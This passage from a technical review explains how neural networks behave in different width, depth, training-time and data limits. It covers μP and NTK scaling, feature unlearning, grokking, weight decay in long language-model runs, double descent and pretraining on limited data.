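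### Why standard networks learn features anyway

If the standard parameterization has a kernel limit, very wide standard networks should either barely change their features or become unstable. In practice they train stably and learn features, and the best learning rate often falls only as about 1/√n, where n is the width, instead of 1/n. Haas, Bordt and colleagues traced this discrepancy to the loss function in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025).

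Most classifiers and language models use cross-entropy loss. A function called softmax first converts the network's outputs into probabilities, and the loss is high if the correct answer has a low probability. The error that training sends back through the network is

error for each output = predicted probability − target

where the target is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. This error always lies between −1 and 1, even if the outputs are enormous. With squared loss, by contrast, the error is the output minus the target. An output of 1,000 then produces an error of about 1,000, which makes the next update larger still, and training diverges.

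Cross-entropy therefore permits learning rates that Yang and Hu's stability requirement excludes. For deep, fully connected networks under plain gradient descent, Haas and colleagues derived the following behaviour:

| Learning rate | Outputs | Change in hidden features |
|---|---|---|
| 1/n or smaller | Bounded | Vanishes with width |
| Between 1/n and 1/√n | Grow with width | Vanishes, but more slowly |
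| 1/√n | Grow as √n | Does not vanish |
| Larger than 1/√n | Diverge | Training breaks down |

With squared loss, training breaks down at any learning rate that shrinks more slowly than 1/n. The result is consistent with the dichotomy theorem, which applies only if the outputs stay bounded. But even at a learning rate of 1/√n, the standard parameterization doesn't match μP, because changes in the first layer's activations still vanish as 1/n.

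Haas and colleagues also tested whether the limited width of real networks could explain the discrepancy. If small errors accumulated over many layers or many passes through the data, the discrepancy should be smallest in shallow networks trained for a single pass, but it was larger there. Large learning rates would also be safer if weight updates gradually stopped lining up with the activations they multiply. In a transformer trained on about 2,000 batches, this alignment barely depended on width. Haas and colleagues also considered early instability that corrects itself during training, but in a simple linear model with squared loss, this mechanism still required a learning rate of about 1/n.

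The main experiments used fully connected networks up to 16,384 neurons wide and language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. With plain gradient descent and cross-entropy loss, the largest stable learning rate fell with width n at close to the predicted rate of 1/√n. In the fully connected networks, the predicted scaling of feature changes was already measurable at a width of 512 or less.

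Adam changes these exponents because it rescales the gradients. In transformers without trainable normalization parameters, the largest stable learning rate fell roughly as 1/n, which is large enough under Adam for hidden layers to keep learning features. With those parameters, it fell more slowly, close to 1/√n.

The growth of the outputs also depends on how many outputs there are. Haas and colleagues analyzed a popular hybrid that combines standard initial weights with μP learning rates. In this hybrid, the initial output layer can amplify changes in the last hidden layer by a factor of roughly

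1 + √(n / number of outputs)

The factor is 1.2 for a language model with a width of 4,000 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and 21 for an image classifier with the same width and ten classes. This difference may be why the best learning rate stayed constant across widths in earlier language experiments with the hybrid but fell as width grew on image data. If the vocabulary stays fixed while the width keeps growing, the language model should eventually show the same problem.

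The explanation also predicts that squared loss should do much worse than cross-entropy under the standard parameterization but not under μP. Haas and colleagues found this pattern in eight-layer networks trained on three image datasets. Together with the learning-rate measurements, this result is strong evidence that the kernel limit fails to describe standard networks partly because it assumes a smaller learning rate than the one that works best.

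### When depth grows as well

These limits all keep the depth fixed while the width grows. If the depth grows too, whether the order of the limits matters depends on the architecture. Hayou (2023), in *Commutative Width and Depth Scaling in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how similarly an untrained network represents two different inputs, using the correlation between their hidden activations.

In a plain ReLU network, this correlation tends to 1 as depth grows, so the network can no longer tell inputs apart. This happens whether width goes to infinity first or grows in proportion to depth. Theorists can prevent it by weakening the nonlinear function in each layer as the network grows. The correlation then approaches a fixed value if width goes to infinity first, but remains random even in the limit if width and depth grow in proportion. A similar difference between the two limits appears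 in residual networks that shrink the running signal at every layer, because each layer's direct contribution fades exponentially with depth.

The order stops mattering for this correlation if a residual network leaves the running signal intact and multiplies each layer's correction by a small enough number. For an untrained ReLU network with multiplier m, Hayou shows that L layers multiply the mean squared size of the hidden numbers by

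(1 + m²/2)^L

This gives:

| Multiplier m | After 100 layers | As depth goes to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 4 × 10¹⁷ | Infinite |
| 1/√L | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| 1/L | 1.005 | 1 |

If every layer has the same multiplier and it is a power of L, 1/√L is the largest one that prevents the signal from exploding.

Even when the limit is the same in either order, one order can be easier to analyze. If the depth L goes to infinity first, the network becomes a random process, and the bound on the finite-depth error shrinks as 1/√L. Hayou took the width limit first, which removes the randomness before the depth grows, and obtained a bound that shrinks as 1/L.

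### Commuting limits during training

Training complicates the analysis because each gradient depends on all the layers, so the layers are no longer independent after an update. In the linear residual networks that Zhang and Hayou studied, the limits still commute for any fixed number of training steps, but the average squared output diverges with depth unless gradient clipping caps the size of each update.

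The proof shows why the average can diverge without a cap. Suppose that, by chance, one weight in every layer amplifies the signal by a factor of at least 1 + 1/(4n). The signal and the gradient then grow exponentially over L layers. The first training step changes every layer enormously, and the next pass multiplies all L changed layers together. For a wide network of fixed width, the squared output grows at least roughly as e^(L²/n), while the probability of such an initialization falls roughly as e^(−L²/(8n)). The output grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the average goes to infinity even though almost no network behaves this way. Clipping prevents the enormous first update.

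Zhang and Hayou also trained networks along five paths, with the width equal to half, one, two, ten or twenty times the depth. On a small regression task and a particle physics dataset, the outputs differed between paths in small networks but approached the same values as width and depth grew. The same happened with five common nonlinear functions, for which they have no proof. In their linear experiments, the error fell roughly as 1/√n with width n, as the theorem predicts, and roughly as 1/L with depth L, faster than the proven 1/√L.

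*Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (Yao, Wu and Gao, 2025) proved a limit for nonlinear residual networks, but only when width goes to infinity before depth. The difficulty is that training uses each weight matrix twice, once to carry the signal forward and once to carry the error back. Theorists often simplify the calculation by pretending that the backward pass uses an independent random copy of the initial matrix. At initialization, this simplification introduces a mean squared error of at most about 1/n for width n, at any depth. After a single training step, however, the two passes become correlated, and the correlation remains even at infinite width.

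The effect of this correlation vanishes as depth increases. In each of the L layers, the correlation contributes about 1/L², compared with about 1/L for the main effect of the weight update. Over all the layers, the correlation therefore adds up to about 1/L and the main effect to about 1. As a result, the simplified theory is inaccurate for an infinitely wide network of fixed depth but becomes exact once the depth also goes to infinity.

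Yao and colleagues tested this by training networks of width 128 on CIFAR-10 with either the real backward matrices or independent copies. The loss curves almost coincided in residual networks with the 1/√L multiplier, even at moderate depth, but not in plain networks or in residual networks without the multiplier. Another experiment suggested that the width and depth limits commute after training, but the theorem does not establish a joint limit. It also assumes that the limiting equations have a well-behaved solution.

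### What the 1/√L and 1/L multipliers change

The choice between a 1/√L and a 1/L multiplier affects both the untrained network and how much each layer can learn. Before training, the corrections from different layers are independent and partly cancel, so L corrections add up to only about √L times the size of one. A 1/√L multiplier keeps their total at about 1, while a 1/L multiplier shrinks it to about 1/√L, which leaves the hidden layers of a very deep untrained network with almost no effect on the signal.

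Training coordinates the layers. Their learned changes reinforce one another, so each of the L layers only has to change the running signal by about 1/L for the total change to be about 1. The amount of change this requires inside a residual block, the group of layers that computes one correction, depends on the multiplier:

change inside the block = (1/L) / multiplier

With a multiplier of 1/√L, the block's own output has to change by only about 1/√L, which is 0.1 for 100 blocks and 0.01 for 10,000. With a multiplier of 1/L, it changes by about 1 at any depth.

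A very deep network with the 1/√L multiplier can therefore learn features in its running signal while each block stays close to its initial state, which is a form of lazy training. This has little effect on a block with one weight matrix, because the block's output is already linear in that matrix. But a block with two layers has its own hidden features, which barely change under the 1/√L multiplier.

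Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have such multi-layer blocks. Chaintron and colleagues report that experiments by Dey and colleagues suggested the 1/√L multiplier is a worse choice for two-layer blocks. Dey and colleagues proposed the CompleteP parameterization, which uses 1/L instead.

The joint limit that Chaintron and colleagues proved applies to two-layer blocks with a 1/L multiplier, provided that the running signal is not too wide compared with the blocks. The relevant ratio is

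width of the running signal / (width inside each block × depth)

The theorem's limit can apply if this ratio goes to zero, but the experiments show a different limit if it stays constant. When the two widths are equal, the ratio is 1/L, so it goes to zero as the network deepens. So the limit can depend on another ratio even in an architecture whose width and depth limits commute.

### Learning features under NTK scaling

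μP and mean-field scaling are not the only ways to obtain feature learning at infinite width. The NTK parameterization has a kernel limit when the width grows at fixed depth, but its features can change if the depth grows in proportion to the width. Li credits Hanin and Nica with the first version of this result, for a single input and one training step, and extends it to several inputs.

Li studies plain networks of width n with L layers, in which every layer divides its sums by √n. The learning rate falls as 1/L, because all L layers contribute to the change in the output. During one training step, the mean squared change in the hidden values grows by roughly 1/n from each layer to the next. At a width of 10,000, this adds up to about 0.001 over ten layers and about 1 over 10,000 layers. The change therefore vanishes at every fixed depth if the width goes to infinity first, but not if depth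 and width grow together.

The resulting network differs from the one that μP produces at fixed depth. The similarities between inputs stay random, as in untrained plain networks, so two networks with the same shape and training data can start with different similarities and learn differently, however large they are. The activation function must also become closer to linear as the network grows. One example is a version of ReLU whose slopes on both sides of zero differ from 1 by about 1/√n.

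This limit doesn't satisfy μP's requirement that each layer update as much as possible. The direct effect of a layer's update on the next layer is about 1/(L√n), compared with the 1/L that μP would require in a deep residual network. The similarities between inputs still change by a non-vanishing amount, so Li argues that theorists should define feature learning by those similarities instead of by the size of each layer's update. The analysis covers one training step. Li expects it to extend to any fixed number of steps, but that would still exclude training runs that lengthen as the network grows.

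## What happens when training is long compared with the width?

Theorems for a fixed number of training steps don't cover runs that lengthen as the width n grows, in which small finite-width errors have time to build up. *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (Montanari and Urbani, 2025) analyzes such runs for a simple network. The network first learns the structure in its data, then loses it, and ends with about the same test error as a kernel method.

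### A network that learns a feature and then loses it

The network has one hidden layer with activation function φ and uses mean-field scaling, which divides the output by n. The input weights u_i start in random directions and always have length 1. The output weights v_i all start at the same value, such as 1. Each input x consists of d independent random numbers, and its correct output is

y = g(w · x) + noise

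Only one direction, w, is relevant, so learning the feature means turning the input weights towards w. No model can predict the noise, so if the noise has standard deviation τ, the lowest possible test error is τ²/2, because the loss is half the squared error.

The number of training examples D grows in proportion to the parameter count N, which is about nd. In the main cases D/N is 0.3, so the network has roughly three parameters per example and can eventually fit every example, including the noise. It trains on the same examples repeatedly, with infinitely small steps. The training time t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, scaled so that the weights change noticeably by t = 1 at any width.

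For large n, training has three phases:

| Training time t | Training error | Test error | Typical output weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | Falls | Falls equally | About 1 |
| Between 1 and n | Falls slowly | Roughly constant | Between 1 and √n |
| n and beyond | Falls to 0 | Rises to that of a kernel method | About √n |

If g is the same function as φ, the input weights line up almost perfectly with w in the first phase, and the test error falls to about τ²/2. In the last phase, their alignment with w (1 if parallel, 0 if perpendicular) drops to about 1/√n. Montanari and Urbani call this feature unlearning. In one of their examples, the test error first approaches the noise floor of 0.045, but their formula for the end of training gives at least 0.128. An error of 0.128 is that of the best linear model, which is all a kernel can learn from this amount of data.

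The final network resembles a kernel method because its output weights grow to about √n, which turns the multiplier 1/n into an effective multiplier of 1/√n, as in the NTK parameterization.

### Why the noise takes so long to fit

A network with small output weights can't fit noise on this many examples. By a theorem of Bartlett that Montanari and Urbani cite, the average size of the output weights must be at least

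τ × √(D/N) × √n / s

where s is the steepest slope of φ. With τ = 0.6, D/N = 0.3 and s = 1, the minimum is about 3.3 at a width of 100 and 33 at a width of 10,000. Output weights that start at 1 have to grow a long way first.

This growth begins as a small correction to the infinite-width theory. For large n and t, the output weight is approximately

v(t) ≈ infinite-width value + c × t/n

where c is a positive constant. At any fixed t the correction vanishes as the width grows, but at t = n it is about c, so the infinite-width theory no longer describes the network. Montanari and Urbani derived the correction for times that do not grow with n and then extrapolated it. Their numerical solutions support a change at t of about n, although they don't determine exactly how the weights then climb to √n.

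The output weights grow slowly while the rest of the network adjusts quickly, so at each moment the training and test errors are close to the values they would reach if the output weights were held at their current size.

### What changes with the order of limits

With D/N constant, the two orders give different networks:

- **Width first.** The network never leaves the first phase. In the example with g = φ, its test error tends to τ²/2 as training continues, and it keeps the feature.
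- **Steps first.** At every finite width, the network eventually fits the noise and loses the feature. Widening it afterwards doesn't bring the feature back.

Taking the width to infinity first removes feature learning under the NTK parameterization but preserves it under the parameterization considered here. If the number of training steps t instead grows in proportion to the width n, so that t = cn, the outcome depends on c. A parameterization that permits feature learning therefore doesn't guarantee that the features persist through a long run.

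If a developer keeps D/N constant, the analysis predicts that larger networks start to overfit later. The best time to stop training is around the end of the first phase.

These predictions rest on strong assumptions. The network has two layers, the data have one relevant direction, training reuses the same examples, and nothing penalizes large weights. Montanari and Urbani also replace the network's error on each example with a Gaussian random function that has the same mean and covariance. The approximation seems good, since ordinary two-layer networks trained by stochastic gradient descent closely followed the predicted curves. For such networks trained on pure noise, the curves for different widths also nearly coincided when plotted against t/n.

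The result proved without the approximation is weaker. The gap between test and training error is at most a constant times (1 + t)²/√n, so overfitting can't begin until t reaches about n^(1/4). For a width of 10,000, that is a time of about 10, while the approximate theory predicts that overfitting begins at about 10,000.

### Losing features without overfitting

The overfitting in this example requires repeated data, but a network can lose features without it. Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning*, studied nearly the same network but gave it a fresh batch of examples at every step. They let the number of steps grow in proportion to n but don't multiply the learning rate by n, so n steps correspond to a training time of only about 1, which is outside the long-training regime. Their equations match those of Montanari and Urbani's first phase,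 except for how fast training proceeds. This kind of unlearning therefore happens even if the width goes to infinity first.

The cause is a mismatch between the activation function φ and the target function g. Both can be split into linear, quadratic, cubic and higher parts. At infinite width all neurons have the same output weight v and the same alignment R with w, and the part of order k in the network's function has the coefficient

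v × c_k × R^k

where c_k is the corresponding coefficient of φ. Suppose φ has linear and quadratic coefficients of 1, while the target has a linear coefficient of 1 and a quadratic coefficient of −1:

| v | R | Network's linear part (target 1) | Network's quadratic part (target −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |

All three networks fit the linear part, but the quadratic part has the wrong sign. Training reduces this error by making v larger and R smaller, until only a linear model remains. Test error falls throughout, whereas it rises in Montanari and Urbani's last phase.

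The example also shows that the solution a network reaches depends on its initial output weights. A network with v = −1 and R = −1 would match both parts exactly, but one that starts with positive output weights doesn't reach that solution. Imai and colleagues' theorem assumes that all output weights start at the same positive value, so it doesn't cover networks that start with mixed signs.

In general, let k₁ be the order of the lowest nonlinear part of φ, and k₀ the order of the lowest nonlinear part that φ and g share. If the output weights start above a certain threshold, the network loses the feature in two cases:

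- **k₀ + 1 > 2k₁.** The activation function has a low-order nonlinear part that the target lacks. The alignment falls as t^(−1/(2k₁)).
- **k₀ + 1 < 2k₁, and the shared parts have opposite signs.** The alignment falls as t^(−1/(k₀+1)).

The example belongs to the second case. Its alignment falls as t^(−1/3), so it halves each time the training time increases eightfold. Either a better match between the activation function and the target or smaller initial output weights can prevent unlearning. In some simulations with the same activation function and target, the initial output weights alone determined whether the features lasted or were unlearned.

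The theorem assumes that R changes much faster than v. Imai and colleagues confirmed this assumption numerically and proved part of it for small R. They also trained networks of width 500 and 1,000 for up to 10,000 steps, and the alignment gradually fell while the output weights grew.

### Grokking goes the other way

Some networks start out like kernel methods and learn features later. In grokking, training loss falls early but test loss falls much later. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) attributes the delay to this shift from the kernel regime to feature learning.

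Their simplest example is a two-layer network that learns the target ½(w · x)² from noiseless examples. They fix the output weights at 1 and multiply the output by an adjustable number, the output scale. When the output scale is large, tiny movements of the input weights change the output a lot, so the network fits most of its training data before its features have moved much. This early fit behaves like a kernel method, which needs about d² examples to learn a quadratic function, whereas a network that learns features needs only about d. If D lies between d and d², the early fit generalizes poorly, but the input weights keep turning towards w and the test loss eventually falls.

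Kumar and colleagues give three conditions for the delay:

- The network starts in the kernel regime.
- Its initial kernel is poorly suited to the target.
- The dataset is large enough for a feature-learning network to generalize eventually, but not so large that training and test loss fall together.

Raising the output scale lengthened the delay, and lowering it removed the delay. Adjusting the output scale was also enough to remove the delay in a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition, a standard example of grokking. The order of limits matters here too, because the network can eventually learn the feature at any finite output scale, but if the output scale goes to infinity first, the network remains a kernel method however long it trains.

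Earlier explanations attributed grokking to weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. Kumar and colleagues found grokking without weight decay, in networks whose weights grew during training, so weight decay can't be the only cause. They argue that large initial weights are associated with grokking because they put the network in the kernel regime. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) treats grokking as a result of poor initialization, which developers can correct by shrinking the initial weights, the inputs or the output, or by enlarging the targets. The role of weight size is still disputed, and *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes its causal relationship to the delay as unclear.

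Weight decay can nevertheless cause a change late in training. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) proves that grokking occurs in several settings with large initial weights and small weight decay. Training is first biased toward solutions that overfit, and a different bias takes over later. Simon and colleagues describe the limit of infinitesimal weight decay and infinite training time, in which training first minimizes the loss and then finds the smallest weights that achieve that loss.

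The second stage also depends on the order in which the number of steps goes to infinity and the weight decay λ goes to zero. With learning rate η, weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, so it needs roughly 1/(ηλ) steps to have a large effect. If λ goes to zero while the number of steps stays fixed, the second stage never begins.

### What decides the direction

The initial output scale is one difference between grokking and unlearning. Kumar and colleagues' networks start with a large output scale and fit the data before their features change. Montanari and Urbani's networks start with a small one, so they cannot reduce the loss without learning the feature.

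A large output scale isn't sufficient for grokking, however. Montanari and Urbani also analyzed networks whose output weights start at about √n. These networks quickly learn the linear part of the target. Their input weights then move a long way, but at right angles to w, so the test error doesn't improve. Their output scale grows with the width, whereas Kumar and colleagues' delayed learning requires a finite one.

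What the remaining training error consists of also matters. In Kumar and colleagues' example, the error left after the early fit is part of the true target, and the network can reduce it by turning towards w. In Montanari and Urbani's example, the error left after the first phase is mostly noise, and the network can fit it only by enlarging its output weights, which destroys the feature. This comparison suggests that long training is more likely to build features when the data are clean and to erode them when the data are noisy and repeated.

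Weight decay could prevent complete overfitting by keeping the output weights small. By Bartlett's bound, a network of width 10,000 in the earlier example can't fit the noise if its average output weight stays below about 33. Montanari and Urbani didn't analyze weight decay strong enough to keep it there.

### Weight decay in long language-model runs

Language-model training provides evidence that rules derived for a few steps stop applying in long runs. One such rule, μP, is meant to let developers reuse a small model's learning rate on a larger one. *Weight Decay May Matter More Than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) reports that the assumptions behind μP held only briefly at the start of training.

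They trained language models with up to about a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, in batches of about a million. That is roughly 19,000 steps, for a width of about 2,000. The optimizer was AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. For each layer, they split the relative change in its output into two factors:

relative change in output = alignment ratio × relative change in weights

The alignment ratio measures how well an update lines up with the layer's inputs, compared with how well the existing weights do. μP assumes that this ratio grows as √n, where n is the width, so the relative change in the weights should shrink as 1/√n. In the experiments, the ratio depended on width at first, but it soon fell to about 1 at every width. From then on, wide and narrow networks needed the same relative change in their weights.

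Weight decay can provide this. After enough steps, its shrinking effect balances the growth from updates, and the relative change in the weights settles at a level proportional to √(ηλ). In the table, a network becomes 16 times as wide and μP divides its learning rate by 16. The last two columns compare the wide network's relative weight changes with those of the narrow one.

| Weight decay rule | λ in the wide network | Early in training | Late in training |
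|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Unchanged | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Independent | 16 times as large | 1/4 | Equal |

The standard rule follows μP throughout training, but in the longer experiments the best learning rate transferred poorly between widths. It transferred well with the independent rule, which overrides μP later in training. Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP mainly acts as an additional warm-up, a period of smaller updates at the start. They could often replace it with an explicit exponential warm-up, although this sometimes needed tuning and was less stable at high learning rates.

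The alignment assumption fails partly because the batch is much larger than the width. Suppose a network of width n takes a step on B unrelated examples. For any one example, its own contribution to the change in the network's output has relative size 1. Each of the others contributes about 1/√n with a random sign, so together they contribute about √(B/n). If n goes to infinity at a fixed batch size, the contribution from the other examples vanishes, as μP assumes. With a million tokens per batch and a width of 2,048, it is about 23 times as large as the example's own. Examples in real batches are somewhat related, especially early in training, which helps to explain why the assumption holds at first.

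Haas and colleagues found in one run that alignment barely depended on width. Kosson and colleagues' runs were nearly ten times as long, which may explain why their results differed.

Over long training, weight decay also removes the initial weights on which much infinite-width theory relies. With η = 0.004 and λ = 0.1, values from one of the experiments, their contribution falls to about 37% after 2,500 steps and 2% after 10,000 if the learning rate stays constant.

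Kosson and colleagues cite a different explanation, from Wang and Aitchison, for why independent weight decay works. In this explanation, the final weights are roughly an average of the updates from the last 1/(ηλ) steps, so keeping ηλ constant lets networks of every size average over the same stretch of data. Kosson and colleagues object that later updates depend on earlier ones, so training isn't simply an average. Both explanations lead to the same rule, so the rule's success doesn't show which is right.

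The evidence comes mainly from experiments with AdamW. The results mostly carried over to image networks, though these didn't need the extra warm-up. Kosson and colleagues expect that optimizers such as Muon, which control the update to each weight matrix as a whole, could behave differently.

### How much data makes the width matter

Finite width can also become important as the dataset grows, even if every network trains until it fits its data. Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022), in *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, trained ReLU networks to learn polynomials and measured when their test error departed from that of an infinitely wide network. For networks close to the kernel regime, the error has two main parts:

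test error ≈ A/D² + B/n

Here A and B are constants. The first part is the error of the infinitely wide network, and the second comes from the random initial weights. They are equal when D is proportional to √n. Atanasov and colleagues found the same scaling for the dataset size at which random initialization accounted for half of the test error. If we ignore the constants, D is only about 100 examples for a width of 10,000.

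For a fixed dataset, the gap between a network's error and the infinite-width error vanishes as 1/n as the width n grows. At a fixed width, more data keep reducing the infinite-width error but not the gap, so even a small gap eventually dominates. Averaging the predictions of 20 networks with different initial weights removed much of the gap. With feature learning, the gap began to dominate only at larger dataset sizes, and the error was lower both before and after that point, because the trained kernels matched the target better and varied less between networks.

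The √n threshold depends on the task. If the infinite-width error fell only as 1/D, the same calculation would put the transition at a dataset size proportional to n. For image or language data, where error usually falls even more slowly, a network might need far more examples than its width before random initialization dominated the error. Atanasov and colleagues saw similar effects in wide image networks on CIFAR-10, where feature-learning networks did better than nearly lazy ones and gained less from averaging.

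## What happens when capacity outgrows the data?

When a network's capacity grows while its dataset stays fixed, the network can eventually interpolate the data, which means fitting every training example exactly, including the noise. Test error often rises as capacity approaches that point and falls again well past it, a pattern called double descent. The peak occurs at a particular ratio of capacity to data, so when both grow, the limit depends on their ratio.

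### An exact example

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, worked out the whole curve for linear regression. The model multiplies each of N input variables by an adjustable weight and adds up the results, so it has N parameters. The correct outputs are

y = w · x + noise

The input variables are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The true weights w have squared length r², which measures signal strength, and the noise has variance s².

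The model trains on D examples by gradient descent, with all weights starting at zero. Training continues until the training error stops falling, so the number of steps goes to infinity before anything else. If N is smaller than D, one set of weights fits the examples best. If N is larger than D, many sets of weights fit them perfectly, and gradient descent converges to the one with the smallest length.

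Let γ = N/D, and let N and D grow with γ fixed. The excess error is the mean squared error on new inputs, minus the noise that no model can predict. It tends to

s²γ / (1 − γ) if γ < 1

r²(1 − 1/γ) + s² / (γ − 1) if γ > 1

The r² term is signal that the model fails to learn, and the s² terms come from noise that it fits by mistake. With r² = 1 and s² = 0.25, the formula gives:

| γ = N/D | Missed signal | Fitted noise | Excess error |
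|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 2.50 | 2.59 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.93 |

A model that always predicts 0 has an excess error of 1. Between γ = 0.8 and γ = 1.33, the trained model's excess error is higher than that.

The peak occurs because the training inputs hardly vary in some directions when N is close to D. The examples barely determine the weights along those directions, so fitting the noise requires very large weights. The true variance is 1 in every direction, but the smallest variance within the training set is about (1 − √γ)², which is 0.086 at γ = 0.5 and 0.0026 at γ = 0.9.

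Past the peak, adding parameters gives the model more ways to fit the same outputs, so the smallest solution shrinks. The squared length of the learned weights falls from 3.4 at γ = 1.1 to 0.13 at γ = 10. The fitted noise is then spread over many small weights and does little harm. However, D examples cover only D of the N directions in which the signal could lie, so the model recovers only a fraction D/N = 1/γ of the signal, or one tenth at γ = 10.

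### What each order gives

The limits in N and D do not commute in this model:

- **Data first.** If D goes to infinity at a fixed N, the excess error goes to 0. It stays there when N grows afterwards.
- **Parameters first.** If N goes to infinity at a fixed D, the excess error goes to r². The model learns nothing about new inputs, and adding data afterwards doesn't change the limit.
- **Both together.** Each value of γ has its own limit, and at γ = 1 the excess error diverges.

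Since the formula is itself a joint limit, it doesn't strictly prove the first two results. For normally distributed inputs, though, there is an exact average over training sets at finite sizes:

s²N / (D − N − 1) if N < D − 1

r²(1 − D/N) + s²D / (N − D − 1) if N > D + 1

These expressions have the same two iterated limits. If N and D differ by at most one, the average error is infinite even for small datasets.

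Adding data can also make the model worse. With 1,000 input variables, raising the number of examples from 500 to 909 increases the excess error from 0.75 to 2.59. With 2,000 examples, the excess error falls to 0.25. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) is about this effect, in which only the amount of data changes.

### More parameters without a harder task

The parameters-first result is less relevant to neural networks than it looks, because widening a network adds parameters without adding inputs. In this model, every new parameter comes with a new input variable, which spreads the same total signal over more variables. Sending N to infinity therefore makes the task infinitely hard.

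Hastie and colleagues also analyzed two cases in which extra parameters add useful information. In one, the correct output depends on more variables than the model uses, so each new parameter can capture some of the missing signal. The error can then be lowest at a value of γ above 1, although it rises again if γ becomes large enough.

In the other case, every input variable is a noisy measurement of a few hidden quantities that determine the output. Adding variables lets the model average out the noise. For natural choices of the settings, the error falls steadily beyond γ = 1 and is lowest as γ goes to infinity. The same order of limits can therefore give the worst model or the best one, depending on the structure of the data.

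This linear theory applies most directly to networks in the kernel regime. Hastie and colleagues caution that the behaviour could change substantially if the network learns its features.

### Double descent in neural networks

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found similar peaks in networks that do learn features. They used image classifiers and translation models, and often gave a fraction of the training images random wrong labels. They varied three quantities:

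- **Model size.** They trained an 18-layer residual network at many widths on CIFAR-10, with 15% wrong labels and 4,000 passes through the data. Test error fell, rose to a peak near the width at which the network could just fit its training set, and fell again.
- **Training time.** With 20% wrong labels, the test error of a large network fell, rose and fell again during a single run. A medium-sized network that could only just fit the data had a U-shaped curve, so it was best to stop early.
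- **Dataset size.** On a German-to-English translation task, some transformers did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000. The larger dataset lowered the curve overall but moved its peak towards larger models.

The position of these peaks depends on more than the parameter count. Wrong labels and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) both moved the peak towards larger networks, because they made the training set harder to fit. Nakkiran and colleagues proposed using effective model complexity instead, which is the largest number of examples on which a training procedure reaches nearly zero training error. They expect unusual behaviour when this number is close to D.

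Widening a network and training it for longer both raise its effective complexity, so either can take it past the same peak in test error. But this hypothesis is informal. Its threshold for "nearly zero" training error is a rule of thumb, and it doesn't specify how wide the critical region around the peak is. Longer training also doesn't always bring a second descent. In Montanari and Urbani's networks, test error rises late in training and doesn't fall again.

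Wrong labels made the peaks stronger, but some peaks appeared without them, for example on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes. Stopping training at the best moment usually removed the peak. Nakkiran and colleagues found one exception, also on CIFAR-100, and no case in which more data hurt a network when training stopped at that point.

### What the best regularization changes

Double descent appears mostly in models with little or no regularization, meaning methods that discourage a model from fitting noise. Ridge regression is the simplest example. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

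penalty = λ × squared length of the weights

Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, proved that, with the best λ, more data never increase the average test error in the regression model above. The best value is λ = Ns²/r², which doesn't depend on the number of examples. The proof holds at every finite size and for any larger λ as well. Using the standard large-size formula for ridge regression, the earlier example becomes:

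| γ = N/D | Excess error without a penalty | Excess error with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 2.25 | 0.35 |
| 1.1 | 2.59 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

At γ = 1 the excess error is now 0.39 instead of infinite. But the order of limits still matters. The excess error is 0 if the data grow first and 1 if the parameters do, because new parameters still make the task harder.

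The 2020 paper avoids this problem in a second model, where the inputs and the task stay fixed and a larger model uses more random combinations of the same input variables. With the best λ, a larger model is never worse than a smaller one in this setting. Image networks with tuned regularization behaved similarly in experiments, but the result isn't universal. Nakkiran and colleagues constructed a case, with unusual inputs and noise that varies from input to input, in which more data hurt even under the best ridge penalty.

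### Language models limited to 200 million tokens

Large language models have usually been trained on so much text that most of it was used only once. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked what a developer should do if computing power were unlimited but text were not. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the same 200 million tokens of web text.

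With the usual weight decay of 0.1, the models overfitted. Loss on new text rose with too many passes through the training text. It also rose with too many parameters, even when Kim and colleagues chose the best number of passes for each size. The model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million. The best loss was 3.75. They tested few sizes beyond the point where the loss began to rise, so the experiment doesn't show whether a second descent would have followed. The largest model was also wider and had fewer layers than the next largest, so the two differed in more than parameter count.

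The loss fell steadily with size once they tuned the weight decay, learning rate and number of passes separately for each model:

| Parameters | Best weight decay | Best number of passes |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 |

With N in billions, the results fit the curve

loss = 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02

The estimated limit for a single model as it grows is therefore 3.43. The curve gives 3.47 at 1.4 billion parameters, so most of the possible gain from size has occurred by that size.

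Kim and colleagues then tried a different way to add capacity, which was to combine K models into an ensemble. The models are trained independently, from different random starting points and with the examples in different orders. To predict the next token, the ensemble averages the models' outputs and converts the average into probabilities. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The table gives the limits for all the recipes.

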